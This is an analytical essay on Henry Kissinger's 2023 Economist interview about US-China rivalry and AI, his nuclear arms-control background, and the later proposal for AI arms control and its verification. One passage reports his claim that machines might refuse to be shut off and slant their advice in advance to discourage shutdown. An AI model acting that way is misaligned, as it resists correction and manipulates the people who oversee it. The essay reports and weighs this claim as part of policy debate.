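# The Economist's 2023 interview with Henry Kissinger on AI and US-China rivalry

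## Kissinger, nuclear arms control and AI before May 2023

In late April 2023 The Economist spent more than eight hours talking with Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, about how the United States and China might avoid a war. The magazine published the interview in May, shortly before he turned 100. Part of his answer was that artificial intelligence (AI) made talks between Washington and Beijing urgent. His model was nuclear arms control, meaning the limits that rivals place on weapons, by agreement or tacitly, and the talks and exchanges of information that support those limits.

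Kissinger came to New York in 1938 with his family, German Jews leaving Nazi rule. He taught at Harvard while advising several government agencies, and in January 1969 became national security adviser to President Richard Nixon. According to the Office of the Historian's *Biographies of the Secretaries of State*, he was the first person to serve as national security adviser and secretary of state at the same time, from September 1973 to November 1975, and he remained secretary until January 1977. In office he pursued détente, a relaxation of tension with the Soviet Union, and negotiated with Moscow over nuclear weapons. The timeline on his website dates his secret visit to Beijing, which began the American opening to communist China, to 1971. His record remains contested, and even the official biography mentions the controversy over his part in US policy towards Chile and Angola.

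### Why two rivals limited their own defences

By the end of the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union each had enough nuclear missiles to absorb a surprise attack and still hit back. Neither could attack the other without being destroyed in return, a condition strategists called mutual assured destruction, or MAD. MAD can support what they call strategic stability, in which no nuclear power has reason to strike first or to race for a decisive advantage.

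Anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs) threatened that stability, even though they only shoot down incoming warheads. American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy* recounts that US leaders learned in 1967 that the Soviet Union was building a ring of ABMs around Moscow. At a summit that June, the US defense secretary, Robert McNamara, tried to explain to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, why this was dangerous. The National Security Archive (2021), which publishes declassified documents, describes Kosygin as "bemused".

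Suppose two countries have 1,000 missiles each, and a surprise attack would destroy 700 of the victim's. The remaining 300 could still ruin the attacker, so neither side gains by striking first. If each country then builds 300 good interceptors, spread across its territory, 700 missiles from a full salvo of 1,000 would still get through, but the interceptors might stop nearly all of a 300-missile retaliation. The country that strikes first now has some hope of avoiding retaliation, and the one that waits may lose its ability to retaliate. Each government can see that the other faces the same incentive. The result is crisis instability, the pressure to strike first because one believes the other side is about to.

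Even without a crisis, each country will want more missiles to get past the other's interceptors, and then more interceptors to stop the other's new missiles. Something like this was already happening. American planners had turned to missiles that carry several warheads, each with its own target (MIRVs). According to a volume from the National Academies Press, a heavy MIRV attack would certainly have overwhelmed any defence then feasible. Briefing Congress in June 1972, Kissinger said that a limit on defences "reduces the incentive for continuing deployment of offensive systems."

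Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in Moscow three weeks earlier. In the text, which the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library reproduces, each country agrees not to defend its whole territory against ballistic missiles. Each could have two ABM sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with no more than 100 interceptors at either. Both sides also agreed not to develop ABM systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. A 1974 protocol cut the two sites to one.

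Each side used its own "national technical means", chiefly satellites, to check that the other was keeping the agreement. There were no inspections on the ground. Each promised not to interfere with the other's means of verification or deliberately hide things from them. The Department of State (1972) explained to Nixon that this would rule out, for example, tampering with a satellite in orbit. If one side saw something suspicious, it could raise the matter in a Standing Consultative Commission, where the other could offer information to clear it up. This was workable because ABM launchers and radars are big, fixed in place and slow to build.

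Kissinger was initially sceptical of banning ABMs. Burr (2001), *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*, a collection of declassified papers, shows that in May 1969 he told Nixon a ban was "probably not in our interest", because it would leave the Soviets better able to retaliate after an American first strike. MAD, the logic behind the treaty, requires that ability. He and Nixon wanted a limited American system, partly as a bargaining chip. Congress was reluctant to pay for it (in August 1969 the vice president had to break a tie in the Senate), and this pushed the administration towards a deal. Moscow had its own reasons to want one. In December 1970 it proposed an agreement on ABMs alone, which, as University of Virginia Press' *Nixon and Arms Control* points out, would have let it carry on modernising its offensive missiles. Burr also gives much of the credit to the delegations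 that worked through the treaty article by article, and judges that Kissinger's secret back channel to the Soviets could not have replaced them.

The treaty also did not settle the arms race. Nixon and Kissinger had rejected a ban on MIRVs, which let one missile carry several warheads and destroy several silos. This brought back some of the temptation to strike first. In *The ABM Treaty*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Spring (1998) objected that the treaty had written into law a policy of leaving both countries defenceless. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) argues instead that it added to strategic stability and helped make later cuts in both arsenals possible. The treaty lasted almost thirty years, until President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal in December 2001.

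### How Kissinger came to AI

Kissinger, who had no technical background, was about to skip a session on AI at a transatlantic conference when the opening caught his attention. The speaker was describing a program that had learned the board game Go by playing against itself and would soon play the world's champions. TIME's *Henry Kissinger's Last Crusade* identifies the conference as the 2016 Bilderberg meeting and says that Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google, persuaded him to attend. Kissinger's account suggests it was in 2015.

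*How the Enlightenment Ends*, which Kissinger published in The Atlantic in June 2018, was his first major public statement on AI. It focuses on AI's consequences for knowledge and, unlike his later interviews, does not mention China or arms control. Kissinger worried that an AI system might misread its instructions for lack of context, as had happened with Tay, a chatbot that was meant to be friendly and turned racist. AI might also change how people think, as AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champions, had changed a game people once played for more than victory. Or it might reach correct answers that it could not explain, leaving societies unable to interpret the world they lived in. He wanted a presidential commission of eminent thinkers, and he complained that governments were more likely to study AI's uses in security and intelligence than its effect on the human condition.

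Within three years he was mostly talking about security himself, partly because of Schmidt. Schmidt chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up, and Kissinger spoke at its November 2019 conference about AI's potential to alter strategic decision-making, Gizmodo reported. In 2021 the two men published *The Age of AI* with Daniel Huttenlocher, a computer scientist and dean at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). According to Diplomatic Courier's *Humanity in the Age of AI*, the book treats AI as a strategic problem because the technology is easy to develop and deploy, has both civilian and military uses, and could be very destructive. No earlier technology had combined all of these traits. Nuclear weapons, for example, are destructive enough, but few countries can build them. The three men did not want the United States to stop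 work on military AI. If it did, they wrote in a passage quoted in Gizmodo's *The US and China Are Gearing Up for an AI Cold War*, "the result would not be a more peaceful world".

In an interview about the book, Kissinger told TIME that an attack by AI-driven weapons may unfold faster than a human brain can analyse it, which gives each side an incentive to make its response automatic. But an automatic system may act on a judgment its owners would never have made. The risk is again crisis instability, with far less time to think. Kissinger added that no one had tried such weapons on a large scale, so no one could say what would happen when AI fighter planes from both sides met. He compared the situation to 1914, when the European powers had planned their mobilisations so tightly that none could stop without putting itself at a disadvantage.

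In December 2021, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Malcolm and Carolyn Wiener Annual Lecture on Science and Technology*, Kissinger acknowledged a limit to the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. He said nuclear technology had been much more transparent, since it "was large and could be counted". This was a serious concession, given how much the ABM Treaty relied on satellites counting launchers. He also saw a risk in talks, because warning an adversary about a danger may require describing a capability the adversary has not yet developed. Above all, he wanted to copy the way thinking about nuclear arms control had started. In the 1950s, professors from Harvard, MIT and Caltech met on Saturday afternoons to ask what could be done about the new weapons, and by his account the idea of arms control came out of those seminars. He said nothing comparable existed for AI inside the United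 States, and between Washington and Beijing there was "not even the beginning of it".

During 2022 Kissinger turned increasingly to Washington and Beijing. At Davos that May, he called the United States and China the greatest threat to each other, and said that a war fought with modern technology, without any prior arms control talks, would be a catastrophe for mankind (World Economic Forum, 2022). Ignatius's *Why Artificial Intelligence is Now a Primary Concern for Henry Kissinger* reports that on 16 November, in remarks for a forum at Washington National Cathedral, he suggested how President Joe Biden might open a conversation with China's leader, Xi Jinping. Biden should tell Xi that the two of them could destroy the world by their decisions, that neither could gain a unilateral advantage, and that they should therefore begin by agreeing not to fight a high-tech war against each other.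 Each country would then create a small institution to inform its leader of the dangers, and the two institutions might stay in touch. This resembles the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty's consultative commission more than its limits on interceptors. Kissinger also thought AI posed a danger that nuclear weapons never had, because nuclear weapons, however destructive, could not start themselves on the basis of "their own perception" of a threat.

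Kissinger's argument in that speech depends heavily on the claim that neither side can gain an advantage, but he does not seem to have held to it firmly. A month later, in *How to avoid another world war* (2022), an essay for The Spectator, he suggested that talks on AI had failed to develop perhaps because they "might disclose new discoveries", which would be a risk in itself. Anyone who thinks a discovery is worth hiding must expect some advantage from it. The two statements are consistent if he meant a temporary advantage in the essay and a decisive one in the speech, but governments in a race may not find it easy to tell which they have.

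Kissinger's last widely reported remarks before The Economist published its interview came from a CBS programme that aired on 7 May 2023. In *Henry Kissinger says he wants to call attention to the dangers of AI*, published in Fortune the next day, Bove (2023) quotes him as trying to do for AI what he had done for nuclear weapons, which was to draw attention to its importance. He said the speed of AI would make it "problematical in crisis situations". He also distinguished the two cases more sharply than before, saying that in earlier arms races one could at least develop plausible theories about how to prevail, whereas this was "a totally new problem intellectually".

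### Washington and Beijing in spring 2023

The two governments Kissinger hoped would talk were on poor terms. Biden had kept the tariffs on Chinese goods that Donald Trump introduced from 2018. In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims. China responded with large military exercises and cancelled several sets of talks between the two armed forces. In February 2023 the United States shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon, and Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a trip to Beijing.

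Taiwan was the most likely place for a crisis. At Davos the political scientist Graham Allison, a former student of Kissinger's, had called it about "the fastest path to a general full scale war" between the two countries. Kissinger, who had negotiated the original understanding about the island, replied that Washington should not drift towards a two-China policy and that Taiwan could not be the core of US-China negotiations. The island also mattered to AI. The Georgetowner's *Man, Machine, and God* (2023) reports that the head of an American chip company told the Cathedral forum that a single Taiwanese firm made 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips.

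Nuclear arms control offered little to build on. US officials told Ignatius that China would not discuss limits on its arsenal until it had caught up with the United States and Russia. The Soviet Union already had a retaliatory force when it entered arms talks in 1969. AFP's *US puts China at center of future arms control efforts* (June 2023) described New START, the last arms control treaty between Washington and Moscow, as "already moribund".

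Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, later described the administration's China policy in The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026) as intense competition, managed to avoid conflict and leave room for cooperation. In 2022, according to *Did America just lose the AI race to China?*, he had officials from across the government work through how an AI arms race with China might go, with scenarios ranging from trade wars to armed conflict. That October the administration sharply restricted sales of the most advanced computer chips to China. Biden presented these export controls partly as help for American industry, but The Japan Times reported in May 2023 that the Pentagon and the National Security Council had "a second agenda: arms control". The theory was that the Chinese military might slow its work on AI weapons if it lacked the best chips, giving everyone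 time to agree on some rules for them.

Calling the 2022 export controls arms control stretches the term a good deal. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union each accepted limits on their own defences because the other did the same, whereas in 2022 Washington limited what China could buy without China's agreement. Kissinger and Schmidt had touched on this difficulty at the Council on Foreign Relations ten months before the controls. Schmidt praised a Trump-era restriction on China's access to advanced chipmaking equipment. Kissinger said that no country would accept another's monopoly of a major technology, and asked what kind of commercial relationship would let each side build up a significant but not dominant capacity. He said no one had ever actively faced that question.

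## What Kissinger told The Economist

The Economist spoke with Kissinger over two days in late April 2023. It published its article online on 17 May and a four-page print version, *How to prevent a third world war* (2023), in the issue of 20 May. It also published the full transcript and a podcast, *Kissinger on avoiding world war*. Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief, and her deputy, Edward Carr, hosted the podcast and focused on China, AI and weak American leadership.

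### The case for restraint

Kissinger thought that China and the United States had each "convinced themselves that the other represents a strategic danger". In a second Fortune article, published the day after the interview, Bove (2023) quotes him comparing the situation to the years before 1914, because "neither side has much margin of political concession" and any disturbance could end in catastrophe. He also described the two countries as powers "of the type where, historically, a military confrontation was inevitable". He said that mutually assured destruction and AI made their case different, and that leaders living under the threat of such destruction have a moral duty to their societies to avoid a war.

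*South Korea deflects on US-China conflict*, a Korea Herald column by Lee (2023), includes a longer quotation that helps explain why Kissinger thought history was no longer a guide. He said that progress in the past often came after terrible conflict, but that now there were no limitations and "every adversary is 100 percent vulnerable". According to the Asia Business Daily (2023), he reasoned that distance and poor accuracy had always kept countries from annihilating an enemy completely, and that AI would remove those limits.

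The argument also depends on what China wants, because American restraint might simply help a government bent on ruling the world. Kissinger told The Economist that the Chinese wanted to be powerful but were "not heading for world domination in a Hitlerian sense", and he considered their system more Confucian than Marxist. He also expected fear of unrest at home to keep China's leaders from a gamble like Vladimir Putin's invasion of Ukraine, according to Re: Russia, in *Realpolitik's creed* (2023). Lee notes that he still wanted the United States to be strong militarily, since coexistence was possible but not guaranteed.

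As a first step, Kissinger wanted the American president to put aside the usual list of grievances and tell his Chinese counterpart that "the two greatest dangers to peace right now are us two". The two countries would then practise restraint without a formal announcement, NEWS.am reported. A small group of advisers, in direct contact with each other, would help prevent escalation, and confidence would grow gradually. Kissinger had suggested a similar opening for Biden and Xi in November 2022. The version the press quoted in 2023 omits the claim that neither side could gain a unilateral advantage, which was the weakest part of the earlier suggestion. He also wanted the two governments to discuss limits on military AI, much as the nuclear powers had discussed their arsenals.

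Kissinger thought the United States and China had five to ten years to find a way to avoid war. Re: Russia interprets this as the time left to settle relations through diplomacy before events become irreversible. The Asia Business Daily put "Third World War Within 5 Years" in its headline, though its article opens by reporting a warning that such a war could break out within five to ten years. Its quotation from Kissinger is milder, only urging the two countries to find a way to avoid war in that time. Lee connects the deadline to AI, which would greatly intensify the rivalry. None of the three sources explains why the deadline is five to ten years rather than longer.

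On Taiwan, Kissinger recalled Mao Zedong telling Nixon in 1972 that China could wait 100 years, and he accused Trump of overturning that understanding and Biden of continuing Trump's policy. He wanted Ukraine to join NATO after the war, partly to restrain it, because it would be the best-armed country in Europe, with the least experienced leaders. He favoured a stronger Indian military. He predicted that Japan was "heading towards becoming a nuclear power in five years". As of December 2025, the Japanese government said its pledge never to possess nuclear weapons was unchanged (NewsX, 2025).

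### What he said about AI

Kissinger said that machines were just beginning to be capable of causing "global pestilence or other pandemics", and he extended this to "any field of human destruction". He also said that humans might lose control of AI. He thought a point was "now quite reachable where the machines can refuse to be shut off", and that once machines recognised this possibility, they could "build it into their advice prior to the contingency". Presumably he meant that a system that foresaw being switched off could slant its advice beforehand to discourage people from doing it.

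Kissinger had worried about something like this for years. In 2018, in the Wilson Center's *'The Key Problem of Our Time'*, he spoke of machines that set their own goals while carrying out what people think is their original design. But he had no evidence of his own on the shut-off problem, and acknowledged that he was relying on others, saying, "Many genius scientists believe that—and they know more than I do." It was reasonable for a diplomat to defer to scientists on computer science, but this part of his case therefore depended on their judgment, and other scientists disagreed with them.

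### How far the comparison with 1914 holds

Kissinger had already made this comparison at a Chatham House event in 2021, where he said that without an understanding with China the world would end up in a situation like the one before the First World War, according to SABC News. By 2023, he thought the world was already in that situation.

The obvious objection to the comparison with 1914 is that nobody had nuclear weapons then. The political scientist Joseph Nye argued in a 2014 column carried by BusinessDay that nuclear weapons give leaders a kind of crystal ball, which the rulers of 1914 lacked, showing what their world would look like after escalation. Kissinger had said much the same at the Wilson Center. He said that none of the leaders who entered the First World War would have done so if they had known the outcome, whereas "we know what conflict will do", and that this made him confident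 of progress.

If foreseeing how a nuclear war would end deters leaders from starting one, the situation in 2023 was much safer than in 1914. But AI might make the consequences of a conflict harder to foresee. This seems to be the best way to connect Kissinger's two themes, although the press reports do not quote him connecting them. He had told TIME that no one knows what happens when two sides' AI weapons meet. A leader could be sure how a nuclear war would end and still misjudge whether a clash between drones near Taiwan would lead to one.

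Nuclear weapons may also fail to prevent a very destructive war in which nobody uses them. In a Literary Hub extract from his book *The Coming Storm* (2026), the historian Odd Arne Westad expects a great-power war to kill millions even without weapons of mass destruction. He thinks the present looks more like the years before 1914 than like the Cold War. In a review, also titled *The Coming Storm*, Lawson complains that the book largely neglects nuclear weapons, which may be partly why the war in Ukraine has not drawn in other powers. Lawson then partly withdraws the complaint. The political scientist Robert Jervis repeatedly warned that policymakers still treat nuclear weapons as ordinary explosives with a bigger blast. Leaders who think that way will not be restrained by foreseeing the destruction of a nuclear war, the effect Nye compares to a crystal ball.

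The comparison has a second problem, unrelated to weapons. Kissinger made two claims about 1914, and the first, that war between powers of this type had always been inevitable, is too strong. The United States overtook Britain as the leading power without fighting it, and even the war of 1914 is poor evidence for the claim. In *The Lessons of 1914 for East Asia Today*, a 2014 article in International Security, Chong and Hall point out that Germany was caught between two allied enemies, France and Russia. Germany planned to defeat France before Russia could mobilise, but new Russian railways, paid for with French loans, were making that harder every year. China faced no equally clear pressure to fight soon in 2023.

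The naval race between Britain and Germany, the most famous arms race of the period, did not lead directly to war either. Britain launched 29 capital ships between 1906 and 1912, and Germany launched 17. Nye writes that Britain had won the race by 1912, and he calls it facile to blame the war directly on it. So even if the United States and China are racing to build military AI, they will not necessarily fight.

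Kissinger's second claim, that governments with little room to concede can turn a small disturbance into a disaster, is much better supported than his first. Chong and Hall reject the analogy between a rising Germany and a rising China, but they think three factors that helped cause the First World War are also present in East Asia: commitments to allies, domestic political pressure and repeated crises. Taiwan involves all three. Trade is not much of a safeguard. According to Quartz's 2014 essay *Could World War III be coming?*, Britain and Germany were each other's main European trading partners, and in 1910 the Kaiser marched second only to the new king at Edward VII's funeral.

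Nye later found the comparison more troubling. Nye (2021) borrows the historian Christopher Clark's image of sleepwalkers and calls 1914 a more worrisome metaphor for US-China rivalry than the start of the Cold War, because the great powers had expected a short Balkan war and got four years of slaughter. This is compatible with what he wrote in 2014, since nuclear weapons give leaders a strong reason to avoid war but do not help them predict which crisis will get out of hand.

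### Whether AI adds a danger of its own

Kissinger named MAD and AI together, seemingly as reasons for the same caution, but AI may weaken MAD. MAD depends on each side keeping enough missiles to retaliate. If AI removes the old limits of distance and accuracy, it might help one country find the other's missiles and destroy them first. Even an unfounded fear of this could produce the kind of crisis instability that ABMs once threatened to cause.

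This would be very dangerous, but AI would be worsening a nuclear danger that has existed since the 1950s. Kissinger had raised the issue of speed on CBS ten days before The Economist's article appeared. AI could leave leaders less time to think in a crisis over Taiwan, but this too would worsen an existing danger, since such a crisis could happen without AI.

Pandemics are a harder case because governments ran biological weapons programmes long before modern AI. The new threat would be the ability of a few people to make a plague. Kissinger and Graham Allison drew this distinction later in 2023 in *The Path to AI Arms Control*. They asked whether AI could let individuals or small groups produce viruses that kill on a scale once reserved for great powers, and they treated the erosion of nuclear deterrence as a separate question. MAD offers little protection against such a group, which may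 have no territory to retaliate against.

Machines that resist being shut off would be an entirely new danger, even for a country with no rivals. Rivalry could make it worse, since a government afraid of falling behind has a reason to skimp on testing. That fear was plausible, since Schmidt said the week the interview came out that the United States was only "slightly ahead" of China in AI.

Kissinger had a fairly good case that AI worsens the existing danger of war between the United States and China, and that alone would justify talks between them. His case that AI creates new dangers was weaker. He relied entirely on other people's judgment for the most novel of these, and others besides the United States and China could cause a pandemic or lose control of AI.

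### Reception

Chinese state media welcomed the interview. On 26 May Xie Feng, who had arrived in the United States that week as China's new ambassador, visited Kissinger in Connecticut to wish him a happy birthday. CGTN's *Ambassador Xie Feng meets with former U.S. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger* (2023) quoted Kissinger's remarks that humanity's fate depended on the two countries getting along and that China merely wanted to be powerful. Two days later, in Global Times' *At 100, Kissinger still razor-sharp on China-US relations* (2023), Chinese analysts praised his realism and doubted that the Biden administration would listen. Both outlets used Kissinger as an American critic of American policy, but neither article mentions AI, the part of his argument that would have required something new from Beijing.

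In South Korea, Lee was more interested in what the warning meant for the country, which a war over Taiwan could quickly draw in. Successive governments had avoided openly discussing the possibility of such a war, and Lee wanted them to work out, for example, what South Korea would do if American forces based there joined the fighting. Choi, the chief editor of another Korean newspaper, the JoongAng Ilbo, recommended Kissinger's advice as a guide to living with China (*Centenarian diplomat's tips on living with China*).

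Some American conservatives thought Kissinger had been too soft on Beijing for fifty years. Daniel Samet, a doctoral student in history, argued this in *Henry Kissinger remains wrong on China*, published in the Washington Examiner. He was responding to the CBS interview, but the criticism also applies to The Economist's. US-China trade grew from $5 billion in 1980 to $691 billion in 2022, and in Samet's view China used the proceeds to build the world's second-best military and threaten Taiwan. He therefore called the opening that Kissinger began "a long-term strategic catastrophe". Anyone who agrees will not want Kissinger's advice on Beijing now. But Samet's argument is about whether the United States should have helped China become powerful. China was powerful by 2023, and the United States still had to consider how to avoid a war with it, whoever was to blame.

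Douglas Roche, a former Canadian senator and campaigner against nuclear weapons, had long reviled Kissinger for the bombing of Cambodia, his part in the overthrow of Salvador Allende in Chile and his belief that tactical nuclear weapons could be used. In *At 100 years old, Kissinger pushes back against demonizing China*, Roche (2023) welcomed the call for dialogue between the American and Chinese presidents and found it "revelatory" that a man who had always put power over morality was now talking about human understanding. But he objected to Kissinger's continued support for nuclear deterrence, and asked why Kissinger would not advocate abolishing weapons of mass destruction if he thought AI might take them out of human control.

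The question is fair but awkward for Kissinger, because MAD was one of his two reasons for thinking that the United States and China could avoid the war that great-power rivalry usually brings. Giving up nuclear weapons would remove that reason for restraint, but keeping them would mean trusting that AI never upsets the balance.

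## The proposal for AI arms control and the objections to it

Kissinger died six months after The Economist published its interview. In those six months he travelled to Beijing once more, and in October he and Graham Allison turned his advice into a written proposal.

### From New York to Beijing

On 23 May 2023, four days before his 100th birthday, Kissinger spoke at the Economic Club of New York. He talked about "technology", and the transcript mentions artificial intelligence by name only in the chairman's introduction (The Economic Club of New York, 2023). He repeated that distance no longer protects anyone, and he named technology and climate as subjects on which Washington and Beijing could come to some understanding. But he added that this "takes two" and China would have to adopt a similar attitude.

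His account of his first trip to Beijing, in 1971, helps explain the kind of meeting he wanted. American and Chinese ambassadors in Warsaw had by then met 162 times to discuss Taiwan, and each time both had stated their demands and gone home. Kissinger arrived with his own list of demands and expected to hear China's. Instead, Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, talked with him about the state of the world "as if we were two college professors". Kissinger concluded that Chinese leaders like to agree on what the two countries are trying to do before they take up particular disputes.

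Kissinger returned to Beijing in July and met the defence minister, Li Shangfu, on the 18th and China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, on the 19th. Caixin Global (2023) and Global Times list AI among the subjects he discussed with Wang, but neither reports what the two men said about it. On the 20th Xi Jinping received him in the villa where Kissinger had met Zhou 52 years earlier. *Xi Jinping Meets with Former U.S. Secretary of State Henry A. Kissinger* (2023), the official account from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, does not mention AI, but official accounts are selective, so the subject may still have come up.

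On 11 October Wang Jisi, a scholar of international relations, visited Kissinger in his New York office. In a tribute on Peking University's website, Wang recalls that Kissinger described his forthcoming article as advice for Biden and Xi's November summit in San Francisco. Kissinger also offered to coordinate the American side of unofficial talks on AI, although he had fallen twice in the previous few days and could not stand. Foreign Affairs published the article, "The Path to AI Arms Control", on 13 October.

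### What Kissinger and Allison proposed

Kissinger and Allison started from the interests that the United States and the Soviet Union found they shared even as they competed. Neither wanted more countries to have nuclear weapons, which led to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. Rogue actors could threaten either country with a bomb obtained in the other's territory, so the two told each other how they kept their weapons secure. Mutual assured destruction (MAD) later gave each a reason to limit itself and to persuade the other to do the same. They had already agreed informally to some restraints, such as not interfering with each other's surveillance.

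In their article, Kissinger and Allison dismissed three more drastic proposals for AI. The entrepreneur Elon Musk had demanded a six-month pause in development, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted to abolish AI, and the psychologist Gary Marcus wanted a global governmental body to control it. Kissinger and Allison thought all three repeated a mistake of 1946, when the United States proposed that a United Nations authority should own all atomic weapons and that no country should build its own. The Soviet Union refused, and had its own bomb three years later. Each of the AI proposals would likewise require leading states to subordinate their sovereignty. Kissinger and Allison wrote that no great power had ever forgone a technology it feared a competitor might use to threaten its survival.

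That is nearly true, though in 1969, when Kissinger was his national security adviser, Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for Moscow. But his government saw little military use for them, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own programme after signing a convention against them in 1972. The episode suggests that a great power will give up a weapon it can do without, but neither Washington nor Beijing sees AI that way. The comparison with 1946 is still a poor argument against Musk's pause, because the pause would have lasted six months and transferred nothing to anyone.

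The article lists three ways in which AI differs from nuclear weapons. First, private companies rather than governments lead its development, and Kissinger and Allison were sure that firms competing so hard would give too little weight to national interests. Second, AI is digital, so nobody can count it like missiles, as Kissinger had conceded in 2021. Its main advances happen in people's minds and in laboratories, and its deployment is hard to observe. Third, AI is spreading too fast for long negotiations. Restraints have to come before countries build AI into their security and before machines begin to set their own objectives, which some experts expected within five years.

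The article recommends that the companies set up internal groups to study the human and geopolitical effects of their work. It also recommends that the president and Congress appoint a commission of nonpartisan former leaders from business, politics, the military and intelligence. The commission would propose mandatory safeguards, including a requirement that companies test new models for extreme risks before releasing them.

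Under the proposal, the United States would begin talks with China while still writing its own rules on AI. Biden and Xi would meet privately, perhaps straight after the Asia-Pacific summit in San Francisco. Each would explain how he personally assessed the risks, what his country was doing to prevent catastrophic uses of AI, and how it kept its companies from exporting risks. They would then set up an advisory group of American and Chinese scientists and others, modeled on Track II diplomacy, in which experts from two countries talk without formally representing their governments. In the longer run, countries with advanced AI would negotiate an international framework and an agency comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

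An agency like the IAEA is a much more modest idea than the authority that Moscow rejected in 1946, which would have owned the weapons. The IAEA mainly checks that countries without nuclear weapons are not diverting civilian material to make them. It has never limited the American or Russian arsenals, and an AI agency modelled on it might not restrain the two countries Kissinger was most worried about.

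The article proposes no limit comparable to the ABM Treaty's ceiling of 100 interceptors at a site, and it does not suggest what the United States and China might eventually cap. It acknowledges that AI is hard to observe and leaves that problem to later talks. This was a sensible way to get two suspicious governments to start talking, but it means the article does not show that arms control for AI is possible.

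### Could anyone check?

Most of the debate over that question did not refer to Kissinger. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #24* covered the article, but the most detailed account of the difficulties, Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, had appeared five months earlier. It compares AI to electricity, and a ban on all military uses to 19th-century states declaring "No industrialization". Narrower bans are easier to define but hard to enforce, because an autonomous weapon may look the same as an ordinary one and a government can change the software after inspectors leave. Inspections may also reveal weaknesses that a rival could exploit. Kissinger had expressed a similar worry in 2021 about describing one's capabilities to an adversary.

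Lamberth and Scharre still thought arms control was possible, because governments could regulate what they can see. If they feared swarms of small autonomous drones, for example, they could ban all small armed drones, whatever their software. Several Cold War treaties worked this way, limiting whole classes of missiles because it was hard to verify which ones carried nuclear warheads. Countries could also agree on how uncrewed ships should behave near other vessels. These measures would not help with AI in nuclear command systems, which a rival cannot observe and where a mistake would do the most harm.

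Computing hardware is more promising, because training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks, and chips are physical objects that can be counted. The count need not be perfect, since a government would have to hide many chips to gain much by cheating.

Better methods keep reducing the number of chips needed to train a model. Lamberth and Scharre cite an estimate that the computation required for a given level of image recognition halved every nine months between 2012 and 2021. If that rate applied to a model that needed 16,000 chips, three years later an equally good one would need only 1,000. A fixed limit on chips would become less restrictive every year. A trained model also takes far less computing power to run than to train, and it can be copied. Meta's LLaMA leaked online despite the company's attempts to control access.

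Research on verification has advanced considerably since then. In 2025 the Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* made deliberately pessimistic assumptions and still found that many agreements could probably be verified without speculative new technology. It also suggested that a serious effort could make rules on AI development in data centres verifiable within a few years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) compares two ways of tracking chips. Physical inspections could begin immediately, but only if governments let inspectors into their data centres. The chips could instead contain a mechanism that proves their location remotely.

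Knowing where chips are does not show what they are being used for. Suppose China promises that a data centre only runs finished models and trains no new ones. Devices on the network cables could keep a tamper-proof record of the traffic between machines. A verifier would then repeat randomly chosen pieces of the declared work on trusted equipment and compare the results with the record. Secret training should show up as traffic that the declared work does not explain. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, the company is building a pilot of this system on one rack of chips. Amodo is a hardware firm with an interest in the idea, and one rack is far smaller than a large data centre. The paper also reports that another firm, Lucid Computing, runs a testbed that a government-funded team tries to defeat, with the failures published too.

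Research is the hardest thing to monitor, but monitoring it is important because a limit on computing power will not hold for long if laboratories keep finding methods that need fewer chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check whether a country is conducting forbidden research, including whistleblowers, automated reviews of code and sting operations. It seems very unlikely that either government would let the other run sting operations in its laboratories.

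Much of this literature sets politics aside. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) assesses the technical feasibility of tracking chips and leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) in Uppsala drew on 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 arms control treaties to work out what inspections an AI treaty would need, but did not consider whether Washington and Beijing could agree on one. Shih, Song and colleagues, who include scholars from both countries, took a step towards the politics by writing *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (November 2026) together. They describe checks based on oversight, on technical proofs and on infrastructure, and say that finding arrangements both sides can accept will take more research and testing. Kissinger and Allison's advisory group might have done this sort of work.

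The objection that nobody could verify an AI agreement is therefore weaker than it was in 2023, at least for large data centres. This also weakens Kissinger and Allison's case against a halt. Great powers refuse to give up a technology partly because they fear that a rival will continue in secret, and good verification would reduce that fear. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a halt to dangerous advances under a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would limit the scale of training and track chips to enforce the limit. Both governments would have to accept far more than they would under a six-month pause, but unlike in the 1946 proposal, no world authority would own the technology.

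### The chip controls

The most direct reply to Kissinger and Allison came from Australia in the week of the San Francisco summit. The Strategist's *AI, arms control and the new cold war* (2023) said it "seems an unlikely proposition" that Washington could persuade Beijing to help stop dangerous AI from spreading while US export controls kept advanced chips from reaching China. The article distinguished containing a rival from containing a dangerous technology, which requires the rival's help.

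Kissinger and Allison noted that China lagged in making advanced semiconductors but did not mention that the United States was trying to keep it behind. The omission is odd, because Kissinger had said in 2021 that no country would accept another's monopoly of a major technology.

Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, makes the complaint from the Chinese side in *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility*, an essay about Kissinger's 2021 book, *The Age of AI*, rather than the interview or the article. She praises his appeals for cooperation but says they "do not reflect the U.S. government's actual position", since Washington restricts China's technology and shows little interest in governing AI together. She offers no comparable criticism of Beijing, so her account of why cooperation is difficult is rather one-sided. Still, an American proposal that ignores these restrictions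 is unlikely to persuade readers like her.

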